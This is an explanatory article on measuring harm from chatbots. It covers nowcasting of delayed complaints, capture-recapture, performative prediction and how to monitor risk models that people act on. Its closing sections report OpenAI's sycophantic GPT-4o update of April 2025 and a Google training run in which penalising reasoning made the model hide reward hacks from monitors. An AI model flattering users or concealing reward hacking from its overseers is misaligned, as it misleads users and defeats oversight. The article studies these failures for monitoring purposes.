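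Developers could adopt fixed publication dates and stored vintages now, because neither requires a complete count. If OpenAI published a new vintage of its mental-health estimates on a set date each quarter, along with the rate for the old conversations when scored by the new grader, outsiders could start to calculate how much its first figures tend to change.

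## How can a rate be estimated before all the reports have arrived?

Many signs of harm reach a chatbot's developer late. Someone who follows bad medical advice in March may complain only in April, after seeing a doctor. The most recent weeks therefore have the fewest complaints and look the safest. Public health agencies have the same problem with reports of disease. They correct for it by nowcasting, which means estimating how many reports a recent week will have once the late ones arrive.

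### The reporting triangle

The correction requires knowing both when each event happened and when its report arrived. Counting by arrival date alone can hide a turning point. According to *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria*, the estimated number of people falling ill each day levelled off from about 20 March 2020, while the number of cases reported each day was still rising fast.

Epidemiologists arrange reports in a *reporting triangle*, with a row for each week in which events happened and a column for each length of delay before they were reported. The cells at the bottom right are empty because those reports haven't arrived yet. The table gives invented figures for complaints about harmful advice on the imaginary service, as of the end of week 4. The example assumes that no complaint arrives more than two weeks after the week in which the advice was given.

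| Week of conversation | Complaints in the same week | One week later | Two weeks later | Received so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 55 | 33 | | 88 | 110 |
| 4 | 60 | | | 60 | 120 |

The numbers received so far fall from 88 to 60 between weeks 3 and 4, but complaints are actually becoming more common. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, fill the empty cells with a version of the *chain ladder*, a method from the insurance industry. For weeks 1 to 3, the developer had 145 complaints by the end of the same week and 232 a week later, or 1.6 times as many. For weeks 1 and 2, the count then grew from 144 to 180, or 1.25 times as many. The estimate for week 4 is therefore 60 × 1.6 × 1.25, or 120. A shorter way to write this is

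$$\text{estimated total} = \frac{\text{reports received so far}}{\text{share that usually arrives by now}}$$

Half of all complaints usually arrive in the same week, and 60 / 0.5 is 120.

The estimate is too high when reporting speeds up. If the developer added a report button at the start of week 4, three quarters of complaints might now arrive in the same week. The true total is then 60 / 0.75, or 80, so the estimate of 120 is 50% too high. Complaints have fallen since week 3, but the nowcast shows a rise. A week later, only 12 more complaints arrive instead of the expected 36, and the estimate drops to 90, which is still too high. The developer can reduce the error by keeping separate triangles for the button and for email, though there is no data on past delays for the button in its first weeks.

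### Adding uncertainty

Even if each complaint always had a 50% chance of arriving in the same week, the number that did so would vary randomly. Sixty early complaints would be compatible with a total of roughly 100 to 143. If that chance also varied from week to week, with a standard deviation of five percentage points, the range would widen to about 90 to 155.

A *Bayesian nowcast* calculates such a range by combining the reports with assumptions about delays and about how quickly the true numbers change. In the model that McGough, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing*, propose, the expected number of reports about week *t* that arrive *d* weeks later is

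$$\lambda_{t,d} = e^{\alpha_t}\,\beta_d \qquad\text{with}\qquad \alpha_t \sim \text{Normal}(\alpha_{t-1},\,\sigma^2)$$

Here *e* to the power α is the expected total for the week, and β is the share of reports that have that delay. The second expression makes this week's total likely to be close to last week's. The computer tries thousands of combinations of totals and delays, favouring those that fit the reports so far. The middle 95% of the resulting totals form the range. Because the earlier weeks in the table have lower totals, the estimate for week 4 would be somewhat below 120.

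McGough and colleagues tested the model on 989 weeks of dengue cases in Puerto Rico and 170 weeks of flu-like illness from ILINet, the US network of clinics. Dengue requires a laboratory test, and on average only 4% of cases were on record in the week symptoms began, compared with 82% for flu-like illness. The typical error, relative to the true number of cases, was 0.60 for dengue and 0.07 for flu-like illness. The 95% ranges contained the final count in 87% of dengue weeks and in every flu week, so they were too narrow for dengue and too wide for flu-like illness. An older method had a slightly smaller error on flu-like illness, but its 95% ranges never contained the final count.

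The model's worst dengue errors resemble the report-button example. In August 1998 and August 2010, early reports jumped by 16 and 17 cases, respectively, after ten weeks in which they had typically changed by two or three. Both times, the model greatly overestimated the total and corrected itself a week later.

To avoid such errors, a developer probably needs to estimate delays from a period short enough to leave out delays from before the last change in reporting, but several times as long as the usual delay. With only five weeks of dengue data, the relative error rose to 7.4, more than ten times the error with 12 weeks or more. But in New York City in spring 2020, *Nowcasting for Real-Time COVID-19 Tracking in New York City* found that two weeks of data worked better than three. The median delay there was only two days, so two weeks already included many complete records.

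Johnson and colleagues get their ranges more directly, from the errors of past nowcasts. They repeat the nowcast for many past dates, compare each estimate with the final count, and use the spread of the errors to set the range. On German COVID-19 data, their 95% ranges contained the final count 96% of the time. This method allows for anything that made past nowcasts wrong, even if nobody understands why, but it can't allow for a change that has never happened before.

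### Eight models in real time

*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) registered its evaluation criteria in advance and collected daily nowcasts from eight models between November 2021 and April 2022. Researchers often test nowcasts on old data instead, when they already know what went wrong. The models estimated how many people who tested positive in a given week would be hospitalized. At the end of that week, the official data contained only 50% to 60% of these hospitalizations. About 85% were included after two weeks, and more than 3% were still missing after 70 days.

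The researchers used a score that penalises both inaccurate estimates and badly chosen ranges. Most models scored about 80% better than the uncorrected figures, and the best scored about 90% better. For the most recent week, an average of all the models did better than any single one. Most teams ignored delays longer than about 40 days, so their estimates were slightly too low. Almost all the ranges were too narrow. One team later included delays of up to 80 days, double its original limit, and got better results.

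The models did badly when reporting changed suddenly. In November 2021, overwhelmed hospitals in Saxony reported late, and most models underestimated the number of patients. In January 2022, Bremen deleted some faulty records, which left earlier nowcasts too high. The best model, which also used the number of positive tests, overestimated hospital cases when Omicron arrived because a smaller share of infected people needed hospital care.

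German authorities based restrictions on the uncorrected figure, with thresholds at 3, 6 and 9 hospital cases per 100,000 people. Bremen had more than 75% of its cases on record the same day, and Saxony had less than 50%. At those rates, once all the reports had arrived, a published figure of 3 would rise to less than 4 in Bremen but to more than 6 in Saxony, past the next threshold. A developer who compares raw complaint counts between countries can make the same mistake.

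Using one set of delays for everyone can make estimates less accurate, because some groups' reports arrive sooner than others'. Johnson and colleagues found that reports about children under five arrived after 3.7 days on average, compared with 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. When they applied national delays to the young children, the error more than doubled, mainly because the estimates were too high. A chatbot product whose users complain unusually quickly therefore needs its own reporting triangle, if it gets enough complaints to fill one.

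### Revisions to flu data

Late reports can push a rate in either direction. ILINet's figure is a share of doctor visits, so a clinic that reports late adds both flu-like visits and other visits. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* gives the example of one US region in January 2015, where the figure was first 6.2%, then 5.6% and finally 5.0%. According to *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*, revisions can reach 25% of the first figure and continue for 40 weeks. By contrast, the first figure for a complaint rate is almost always too low, because the developer can count all conversations immediately and only the complaints arrive late.

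Forecasts that start from a wrong figure inherit the error, and *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts for seasonal influenza in the U.S* notes that forecasts tend to be less accurate when the first figures are later revised by larger amounts. Brooks, Farrow and colleagues (2018), in *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions*, explain that first figures tend to be too low early in the flu season and too high near its end. A forecaster who trusts them will first predict a peak that is too low and too late, and later an epidemic that lasts too long.

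One forecasting system accounts for late reports by simulating the revisions they may cause. For each recent week, it draws possible corrections from past ones, favouring those made to similar figures at a similar time of year, then forecasts from the corrected figures. The system was the most accurate of 14 entries in the CDC's 2015/16 forecasting contest, but it also combined several forecasting methods, so the result doesn't show how much simulating the revisions helped.

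Even complete figures can mislead around holidays, as they did at Christmas 2012. *Flexible Modeling of Epidemics with an Empirical Bayes Framework* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2015) reports that visits for flu-like illness fell from 14,995 to 13,909 in Thanksgiving week 2013. But total visits fell much further, from 869,362 to 661,282, so the flu-like share rose from 1.7% to 2.1%. The flu season therefore began that week by the CDC's threshold of 2%. Complaints per conversation could rise in the same way over a holiday, when people stop using a chatbot for routine office work.

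### Data "as of" each date

A fair test of a nowcast needs an archive of earlier versions of the data. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes an archive that stores each value with the day the events happened and the day the archive issued the value. When a figure changes, the archive adds a new record and keeps the old one. Researchers can request the data "as of" any past day, which many of the original sources don't allow.

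In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) used this archive to test whether insurance claims, surveys and Google searches improved forecasts of COVID-19 cases in 306 US regions. When they repeated the test with final data, the forecasts looked up to 10% more accurate than they would have been at the time. Two measures of COVID-like illness from insurance claims performed about equally well with final data, but the one with smaller revisions performed better with the data available on each date.

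The archive had no early versions of the Google search data, so McDonald and colleagues used the final values as if they had been available immediately. In 2020, the real data came at least a week late. Searches were the only signal that improved forecasts on average while cases were rising, which is when a warning matters most, but that advantage might have been smaller in real use.

A chatbot developer can build such an archive by recording when each conversation took place, when the complaint arrived and when an expert reached a verdict, without overwriting old entries. Daily counts for each combination of dates are enough to test a nowcast, so the archive doesn't have to contain anyone's messages.

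### Incident reports and review queues

Serious incidents, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, are much rarer than complaints, so nowcasts of them are less precise. If a developer has received four reports about last month and 40% usually arrive by now, the estimated total is ten, but the actual total could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 by chance alone. News coverage of one incident may also prompt people to report older ones, which makes past delays a poor guide to how many reports are still to come.

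With expert review, the developer causes the delay. When flags increase but the number of experts doesn't, the queue grows and a smaller share of verdicts arrives on time. A nowcast that assumes the usual share will then be too low, as in Saxony, and this will tend to happen when harm is rising.

The order of review can also bias the estimate. Suppose experts have read the 400 highest-scoring of 1,000 flagged conversations and found harmful advice in 240. Applying that 60% rate to all 1,000 gives an estimate of 600 cases. But the remaining conversations have lower scores and contain only 205 cases, so the true total is 445. Urgent conversations should still go first, but the developer can also send a random sample of the flagged conversations straight to the experts and base the estimate on that sample.

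### Reports that never come

A delay model is fitted to reports that eventually arrived, so it can't estimate how many people will never report anything. A change in that number can make a count of reports almost meaningless.

This happened to US counts of COVID-19 cases in 2022, when the federal government distributed home tests without a central system for recording the results. By that summer, home tests made up more than 80% of the testing that participants reported in one US study, *Unreported SARS-CoV-2 Home Testing and Test Positivity*. *Tracking COVID-19 Infections Using Survey Data on Rapid At-Home Tests* (Santillana, Uslu and colleagues, 2024) compared official counts with a repeated online survey of 306,799 adults, who said whether and when they had tested positive. The correlation between the monthly figures was 0.96 until January 2022 and 0.55 over the following year. For that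 year, the survey implied about 79 million confirmed infections (95% confidence interval 71 to 86 million), while the official count was 25 million.

The survey's correlation with measurements of the virus in wastewater fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, while the official count's correlation with them fell from 0.79 to 0.31. This is good evidence that the survey still followed the ups and downs of the epidemic, but it doesn't confirm the level of 79 million. The survey's participants were volunteers from online panels, and another survey estimated that official counts missed 2.6 million home-diagnosed cases over two months of spring 2022, whereas Santillana and colleagues' figures imply about 6 million. The official count was clearly far too low, but the exact size of the undercount is unknown.

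A perfect delay model would have predicted the official 25 million. The same limit applies to the chatbot's new report button, which may prompt more people to complain as well as let them complain sooner. If one in 100 harmful conversations leads to a complaint, 10,000 such conversations produce 100 complaints. If the button raises that to two in 100, the same 10,000 conversations produce 200. Complaints could also disappear if companies that build products on the chatbot began handling complaints themselves.

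*The prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 infection and other public health outcomes*, a study of New York City's undercounted surge in spring 2022, recommends regular surveys of representative samples alongside case reports. A developer could ask a random sample of users whether they had received advice that turned out to be harmful. This would detect harm to people who never complain, but not to those who still believe the advice was good.

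### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

*Capture–recapture* estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists by counting how many cases appear on both. Ecologists use it to count animals. If they mark 200 fish in a lake, later catch 150 and find marks on 30 of them, then about a fifth of the fish have marks and the lake contains about 1,000. In general,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

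where the *n*'s are the lengths of the two lists and *m* is the number of cases on both.

For the imaginary service, one list could be a week's complaints and the other the grader's correct flags. Suppose experts confirm that 100 complaints concern harmful advice, and the grader had flagged 80 of those conversations. The expert-labelled sample of flags implies that about 8,000 flags that week were correct. The estimated total is 100 × 8,000 / 80 = 10,000 cases, which is the true number. With 100 complaints and 1,000 labelled flags, the 95% range is about 8,900 to 11,300.

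The developer doesn't have to wait for all the complaints. If only 50 have arrived and the grader had flagged 40 of them, the estimate is still 10,000, as long as the grader is equally likely to flag early and late complaints.

The formula assumes that the lists are *independent*, meaning that the grader is as likely to flag a case that leads to a complaint as one that doesn't. This is often false. Users may complain mostly about blatant cases, which the grader also finds easily. If the grader had flagged 95 of the 100 cases that users complained about, the estimate would fall to about 8,400. If most complaints came from speakers of languages that the grader handles badly, and it had flagged only 50, the estimate would rise to 16,000. The true number is 10,000 in both cases. Making a separate estimate for each language would reduce the second error. The first is harder to reduce this way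 because the developer can't easily sort unreported cases by how blatant they are.

The developer also has to match the lists correctly. If ten of the 80 flagged conversations couldn't be linked to their complaints, perhaps because users complained by email without identifying the conversation, the estimate would rise to about 11,400.

A third list, such as cases from a random expert review, can show whether two of the lists overlap more than independent lists would. The developer still has to assume something about the cases that appear on none of the lists. In world B of the two-medicines example, the grader misses all 5,000 extra cases, and users who haven't heard of the new trial don't complain about them. Those cases are on neither list, so capture–recapture still estimates 10,000 cases when there are actually 15,000.

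## What happens when the model changes the people and data being measured?

A chatbot and its developer change how much harm occurs, while late reports and a faulty grader only distort the record of it. Users learn what the chatbot will answer, some of them leave, and a developer who finds people in danger usually tries to help them. These changes can make a useful safety tool look useless and a worsening model appear to improve.

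### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* when it influences the outcome being predicted. If a bank expects a borrower to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution *D*. The paper replaces *D* with *D(θ)*, the distribution that results when people act on a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts).

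An *optimal* model has the lowest average error on the data that it produces itself. A *stable* model is one that retraining would leave unchanged, because no other model fits the stable model's data better:

$$\theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta) \qquad\quad \theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

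Here *Z* is a data point, ℓ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) and 𝔼 is the average.

Suppose the imaginary service adds a tool that flags users who seem at risk of harm. It flags 1,000 people a month, of whom 450 would come to harm without help. A call from a counsellor prevents harm for 60% of those who would otherwise come to it. The model has a single parameter θ, the predicted share of flagged users who will come to harm, and each month the developer resets it to the previous month's observed share. A cautious developer calls a random share 2θ of flagged users, so the share harmed is 0.45 × (1 − 0.6 × 2θ), or 0.45 − 0.54θ. A more reactive developer calls a share 4θ, or everyone if 4θ exceeds 1.

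| Month | Cautious: predicted | Called | Harmed | Reactive: predicted | Called | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.0% | 90% | 20.7% | 45.0% | 100% | 18.0% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 41% | 33.8% | 18.0% | 72% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 68% | 26.7% | 25.6% | 100% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 53% | 30.6% | 18.0% | 72% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 61% | 28.5% | 25.6% | 100% | 18.0% |

The cautious developer's predictions settle at 29.2%. The reactive developer's predictions rise and fall forever, because a good month leads to fewer calls, which then lead to a bad month.

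Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. For yes-or-no outcomes, this movement is the change in the share of cases, so ε is 0.54 for the cautious developer and 1.08 for the reactive one. The slope of the loss changes by at least γ for each unit that the parameters move, which gives the loss a clear lowest point, and by at most β for each unit that the parameters or the data move. With squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.54 for the cautious developer.

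If ε is too large, or the loss lacks either property, retraining can fail to settle. A learning method that changes the model more gradually may still work. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, no matter how the data respond to the model, an algorithm reaches stability if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. For example, if the reactive developer predicted the average of all past months instead of repeating the last one, the predictions would settle at about 21.6%.

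A stable model is not necessarily safe. At the cautious developer's stable point, 292 people are harmed every month. The reactive developer's unstable predictions lead to about 218 a month on average, and calling everyone would reduce that to 180. Retraining only makes the predictions agree with the data. It doesn't tend to reduce harm unless the developer acts on the predictions in a way that reduces it.

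Stability doesn't guarantee the lowest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues use the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra point of forecast adds 0.2 points. The stable forecast is 75%, which matches how often the coin then lands heads. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A company that rewards its models only for predicting users well therefore has a reason to make users more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models are close together when the model's effect on the data (ε) is small, so this matters most where a model strongly influences people.

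Their theory also assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. That is doubtful for a chatbot, because if last year's model were released again today, its users would have had another year to learn how chatbots respond.

### When help hides the harm

Suppose the developer gives up on predicting and simply calls all 1,000 flagged users. Of the 450 who would have come to harm, the calls protect 270, and the developer sees harm in 180. The tool was right about 450 people, but its positive predictive value looks like 18% instead of 45%. In general,

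$$\text{observed value} = \text{true value} \times (1 - h\,e)$$

where *h* is the share of flagged users who get help and *e* is the share of harm that the help prevents. With perfect help for everyone, the tool would appear never to be right.

The tool's sensitivity looks worse too. Suppose the tool also missed 150 people who came to harm. It then found 450 of 600 cases, or 75%, but the developer sees only 180 flagged cases and 150 missed ones, which gives 55%. A developer who believed these figures might switch the tool off, and 270 more people a month would then come to harm.

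Doctors have long known this problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. The paper calls such a model a "victim of its own success" because clinicians respond to its predictions with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop in blood pressure and make the model seem to have exaggerated the risk.

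When people act on a model's predictions, they change the data used to train the next model, which can introduce errors. Scotland's SPARRA tool scores people's risk of an emergency hospital admission, and family doctors already see the scores from version 3. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that these doctors may act on the scores, which complicates the move to version 4. If a doctor prevents a flagged patient's admission, the patient looks low-risk in the new training data. A new model could then give similar patients low scores, and their doctors would stop intervening.

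Predictions can also make themselves come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts a model of hospital readmission, where a high score leads to preventive care, with a model of mortality, where a high score may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Suppose 50% of high-risk patients and 10% of low-risk patients die under normal care. If doctors withdraw treatment early from the high-risk group, its death rate might rise to 70%. The model would then separate the two groups better, even though 20 more of every 100 high-risk patients would die. If extra care instead lowers that group's death rate to 20%, the model would separate the groups less well, even though 30 more of every 100 high-risk patients would survive.

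*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows exactly when a model will stay accurate after deployment and still do harm. It also finds that a drop in discrimination, the model's ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients, may be a sign that the model is doing good. An accuracy alarm responds the same way to that kind of drop and to a real failure, so the developer needs to know what would have happened without the model's help.

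### Monitoring a model that people act on

The simplest approach is to monitor only untreated people, since no treatment changed their outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) show in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that this can work under either of two conditions.

One assumption is that, among people with the same predicted risk, whoever decides on treatment doesn't favour those whose actual risk is higher. On the imaginary service, this would hold if counsellors called flagged users with equal scores in random order until they ran out of time. The users they didn't reach would come to harm at the true rate of 45%.

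The other condition allows such choices, provided the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose counsellors first call the users who sound most desperate, and 30% of the others come to harm. That figure underestimates the tool's accuracy. But if it later rises to 40% while the counsellors choose in the same way, the 10-point rise is real. The condition fails if counsellors come to trust the tool more, or get better at spotting who is in danger.

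A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, alarm adds up the differences between predicted and actual outcomes over time. An excess of two percentage points can't be detected in any one patient but comes to 10 extra cases in 500. Researchers tested the alarm on a calculator that predicts nausea after surgery. When they left the calculator unchanged, the alarm went off during the COVID-19 pandemic, but when they kept retraining the calculator, its predictions stayed accurate. Too much trust in a model can delay such an alarm, because if clinicians treat nearly everyone the model flags, few untreated patients are left to monitor.

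A second method gives more weight to uncalled users who were likely to be called. If each flagged user has a 10% chance of getting no call, each uncalled user counts as ten. So if 45 of 100 uncalled users are harmed, an estimated 450 of all 1,000 flagged users would have been harmed without calls. The developer can set these chances by randomizing who gets a call, or estimate them from past decisions. The method doesn't work for a type of user whom counsellors always call, because it has no uncalled users of that type to count.

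*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compared such methods in a simulation. A model predicted which patients would need an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, and clinicians could book a follow-up appointment after five days. The researchers made the predictions go wrong from the 500th patient onwards and measured how long six alarms took to go off. The alarms used three checks, each with and without randomized treatment: average accuracy, accuracy within chosen groups, and whether predictions were overconfident in any group.

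A naive alarm that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest when the change affected every patient, but largely because the model's positive predictive value had already dropped when clinicians began acting on its predictions. In other cases, it was among the slowest. Of the alarms that accounted for treatment, the check for overconfidence was consistently the best, and it worked about as well without randomization as with it.

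Randomizing sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it down when the change affected those without one. Clinicians who decided for themselves left more patients without a follow-up, so there were more data on that group. Anyone planning a randomized holdout should therefore first simulate the changes they most want to catch, since unrandomized data may be enough. However, alarms based on unrandomized data require a record of everything that influenced the treatment decision, and nobody can verify from the data that the record is complete.

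Treatment can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* ranks four situations by difficulty. In the hardest, some patients get the treatment without an alert, for instance because the standard of care has changed. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an update that made it suggest a helpline to every distressed user, flagged or not.

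A developer may not know whether its model's predictions affect outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test for this, called OP-AB, which intervenes on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. The paper recommends repeating the test where the answer may change over time.

### Is it right to withhold help?

A *randomized holdout* is a randomly chosen group of people from whom the developer withholds an intervention to see what happens without it. If the imaginary service leaves 100 of its 1,000 flagged users uncalled, about 45 of them will come to harm, compared with 18 if counsellors had called them. The developer learns that the tool's positive predictive value is 45%, give or take 10 percentage points, but about 27 more people come to harm. Cutting the margin to 5 points would require leaving 380 users uncalled, and about 103 more of them would come to harm than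 if counsellors had called them all.

The argument for a holdout is strongest when nobody knows whether the help works. A message about a crisis line might comfort people, annoy those the tool flagged by mistake, or drive someone in trouble away from the only place they were willing to talk. Without a holdout for comparison, a developer could keep sending a useless or harmful message to millions of people. Researchers test medicines against placebos for the same reason, though their patients agree to take part.

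If a developer already has good evidence that its help for people at risk of suicide works, withholding that help to improve a statistic would leave identifiable people in danger. They haven't agreed to this, and the benefit goes mostly to others. This is very hard to justify, especially since the developer can learn much of what it needs in other ways.

Experts can label the conversation as it stood when the tool flagged it, before anyone intervened, so nothing that happens later can mask the label. The label shows, for example, whether the user was expressing suicidal intent, but not whether the user would have acted on it. The experts shouldn't see the tool's score, because it could influence their labels. Feng and colleagues list a similar circular bias, in which hospitals are more likely to readmit patients because a model had called them high-risk.

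If the developer has reliable evidence from elsewhere of how much harm the help prevents, it can calculate the true value from the observed one. With an observed value of 18% and help that prevents 60% of harm, the true value is 0.18 / 0.4, or 45%. The result is sensitive to that evidence, since it would be 36% if the help prevented 50% of harm and 60% if the help prevented 70%.

A cut-off can provide a comparison without an experiment. Suppose counsellors call everyone with a score of at least 0.70. Users at 0.69 and 0.71 are probably much alike, so if harm comes to 20% of users at 0.69 but only 8% of those at 0.71, the calls seem to prevent about 60% of the harm. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, who may respond differently from those in the greatest danger.

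When there are too few counsellors to call every flagged user, choosing whom to call by lottery creates an uncalled group without reducing the number of calls. The lottery can still do harm if the counsellors could otherwise have picked out the most urgent cases, because some of those users may not be called. The developer can limit this harm by calling the highest-risk users first and holding the lottery among the rest.

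Feng and colleagues also mention *encouragement designs*, in which everyone can have the treatment but only some people get extra encouragement to take it. Suppose half of flagged users see an ordinary offer of a call, which 40% accept, and half see a more prominent offer, which 60% accept. The share harmed is 34.2% in the first group and 28.8% in the second. Raising acceptance by 20 percentage points reduced harm by 5.4 points, so a call lowers a person's risk by 5.4 / 0.2, or 27 points. If calls lower everyone's risk by that much, the share harmed without any calls would be 34.2% + 0.4 × 27, or 45%.

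This design denies nobody help, but it needs about 1,150 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while comparing calls with no calls needs about 43. If the developer would otherwise have shown everyone the prominent offer, showing some users the ordinary one leads to about 62 more people harmed, compared with about 12 in the small holdout. Someone who cares only about the total number harmed would prefer the holdout, but someone who thinks it is worse to refuse a person help than to offer it less prominently would not. The design is easiest to defend when users already get the ordinary offer, because then the experiment makes nobody worse off than before.

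### Users who leave, persist or grow attached

Users also change the data without any intervention when they leave, and those a chatbot serves worst are often the most likely to do so. Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 10,000 users get harmful advice in 1% of their conversations and the rest in 0.1%. If everyone talks equally often, the overall rate is 0.19%. If half of the badly served group then stops using the chatbot, the rate falls to 0.15%. Standardising for the mix of users would correct this only if the developer had recorded what set those 1,000 people apart.

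To see this kind of loss, the developer has to follow a *cohort*, a fixed group of people such as everyone who signed up in March, and keep those who leave in the total. Most published trends instead compare whoever was active in each period. Anthropic's finding that troubling conversations became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025 is one such comparison, so it can't show whether any individual user changed.

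Even figures measured from each person's sign-up date can mislead. Some of the 50% growth in daily messages that OpenAI found over people's first six months could come from light users quitting. If 500 people send two messages a day and 500 send six, the average is four. If 400 of the light users then leave, the average among those who remain rises by a third to 5.3, though nobody is sending more messages. Comparing the same people at both dates would remove this effect.

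Attachment, by contrast, keeps people in the sample. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 account holders. Ten are emotionally dependent on it and use it every week, while the others use it one week in four. Dependent users are 0.1% of account holders but 0.4% of the people active in a given week. If the others start to visit every second week, the weekly rate drops to 0.2%, even though the same ten people are still dependent. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment could change for the same reason. To learn whether people grow more attached over time, a developer should measure the same users at sign-up, after a month and after six months.

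People also change what they use a chatbot for. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people had started to use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which OpenAI had seen less of a year earlier. A sample of test conversations from 2024 would have underrepresented requests for such advice.

Users learn from refusals to keep trying. Suppose a chatbot refuses a dangerous request 80% of the time and people try up to twice. If each try is independent, 36% of them get an answer. The developer then raises the refusal rate to 90%, and people respond by trying up to five times. Now 41% get an answer, even though the share of dangerous requests the chatbot answers has halved from 20% to 10%. The developer would notice this only by grouping attempts by person and counting people as well as messages.

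People who reword a request may also get past the grader. Perdomo and colleagues treat this as a form of *strategic classification*, in which people change whatever a classifier looks at. In their model, each person picks the version *x′* of their details *x* that gives the best result after subtracting the effort of changing them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{x'}\ \bigl[\,u(x',\theta) - c(x',x)\,\bigr]$$

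Here *u* is the benefit under model θ and *c* is the cost. The paper's example is a loan applicant who changes the number of credit lines in their name to look more creditworthy, without becoming more likely to repay. Applicants can't change their age, so a lender can rely on it more.

Someone who wants instructions for making a poison can easily replace the word "poison" in their question, but a useful answer must still contain the instructions. A grader that reads the chatbot's answer should therefore stay accurate longer than one that looks for suspicious words in the question. Retraining the grader on the new wordings helps only until users change them again, unless rewording each time takes too much effort.

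### The sycophancy episode of April 2025

The developer's training can have a much stronger effect than any user. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

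Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the good results from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

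OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B comparison was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such tests. For example, users might give a thumbs-up to 70% of honest answers and 80% of flattering ones. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 50%, the thumbs-up rate rises from 71% to 75%. OpenAI would wrongly read this as an improvement, and a larger test would only make it more confident in that conclusion.

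Ratings may not have been the only cause, because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good alone, and it described its account as an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let poor behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The first two would address the failure directly. It is less clear that the third would help, because someone who has grown dependent on a flattering chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

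### The penalty on Gemini's written reasoning

Google found a similar effect in models' written reasoning, which many developers hope to use as a safety signal. A developer can search this reasoning for signs of *reward hacking*, where a model takes a shortcut to a high training score without doing the task properly. For example, a programming model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

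*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
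|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features associated with reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

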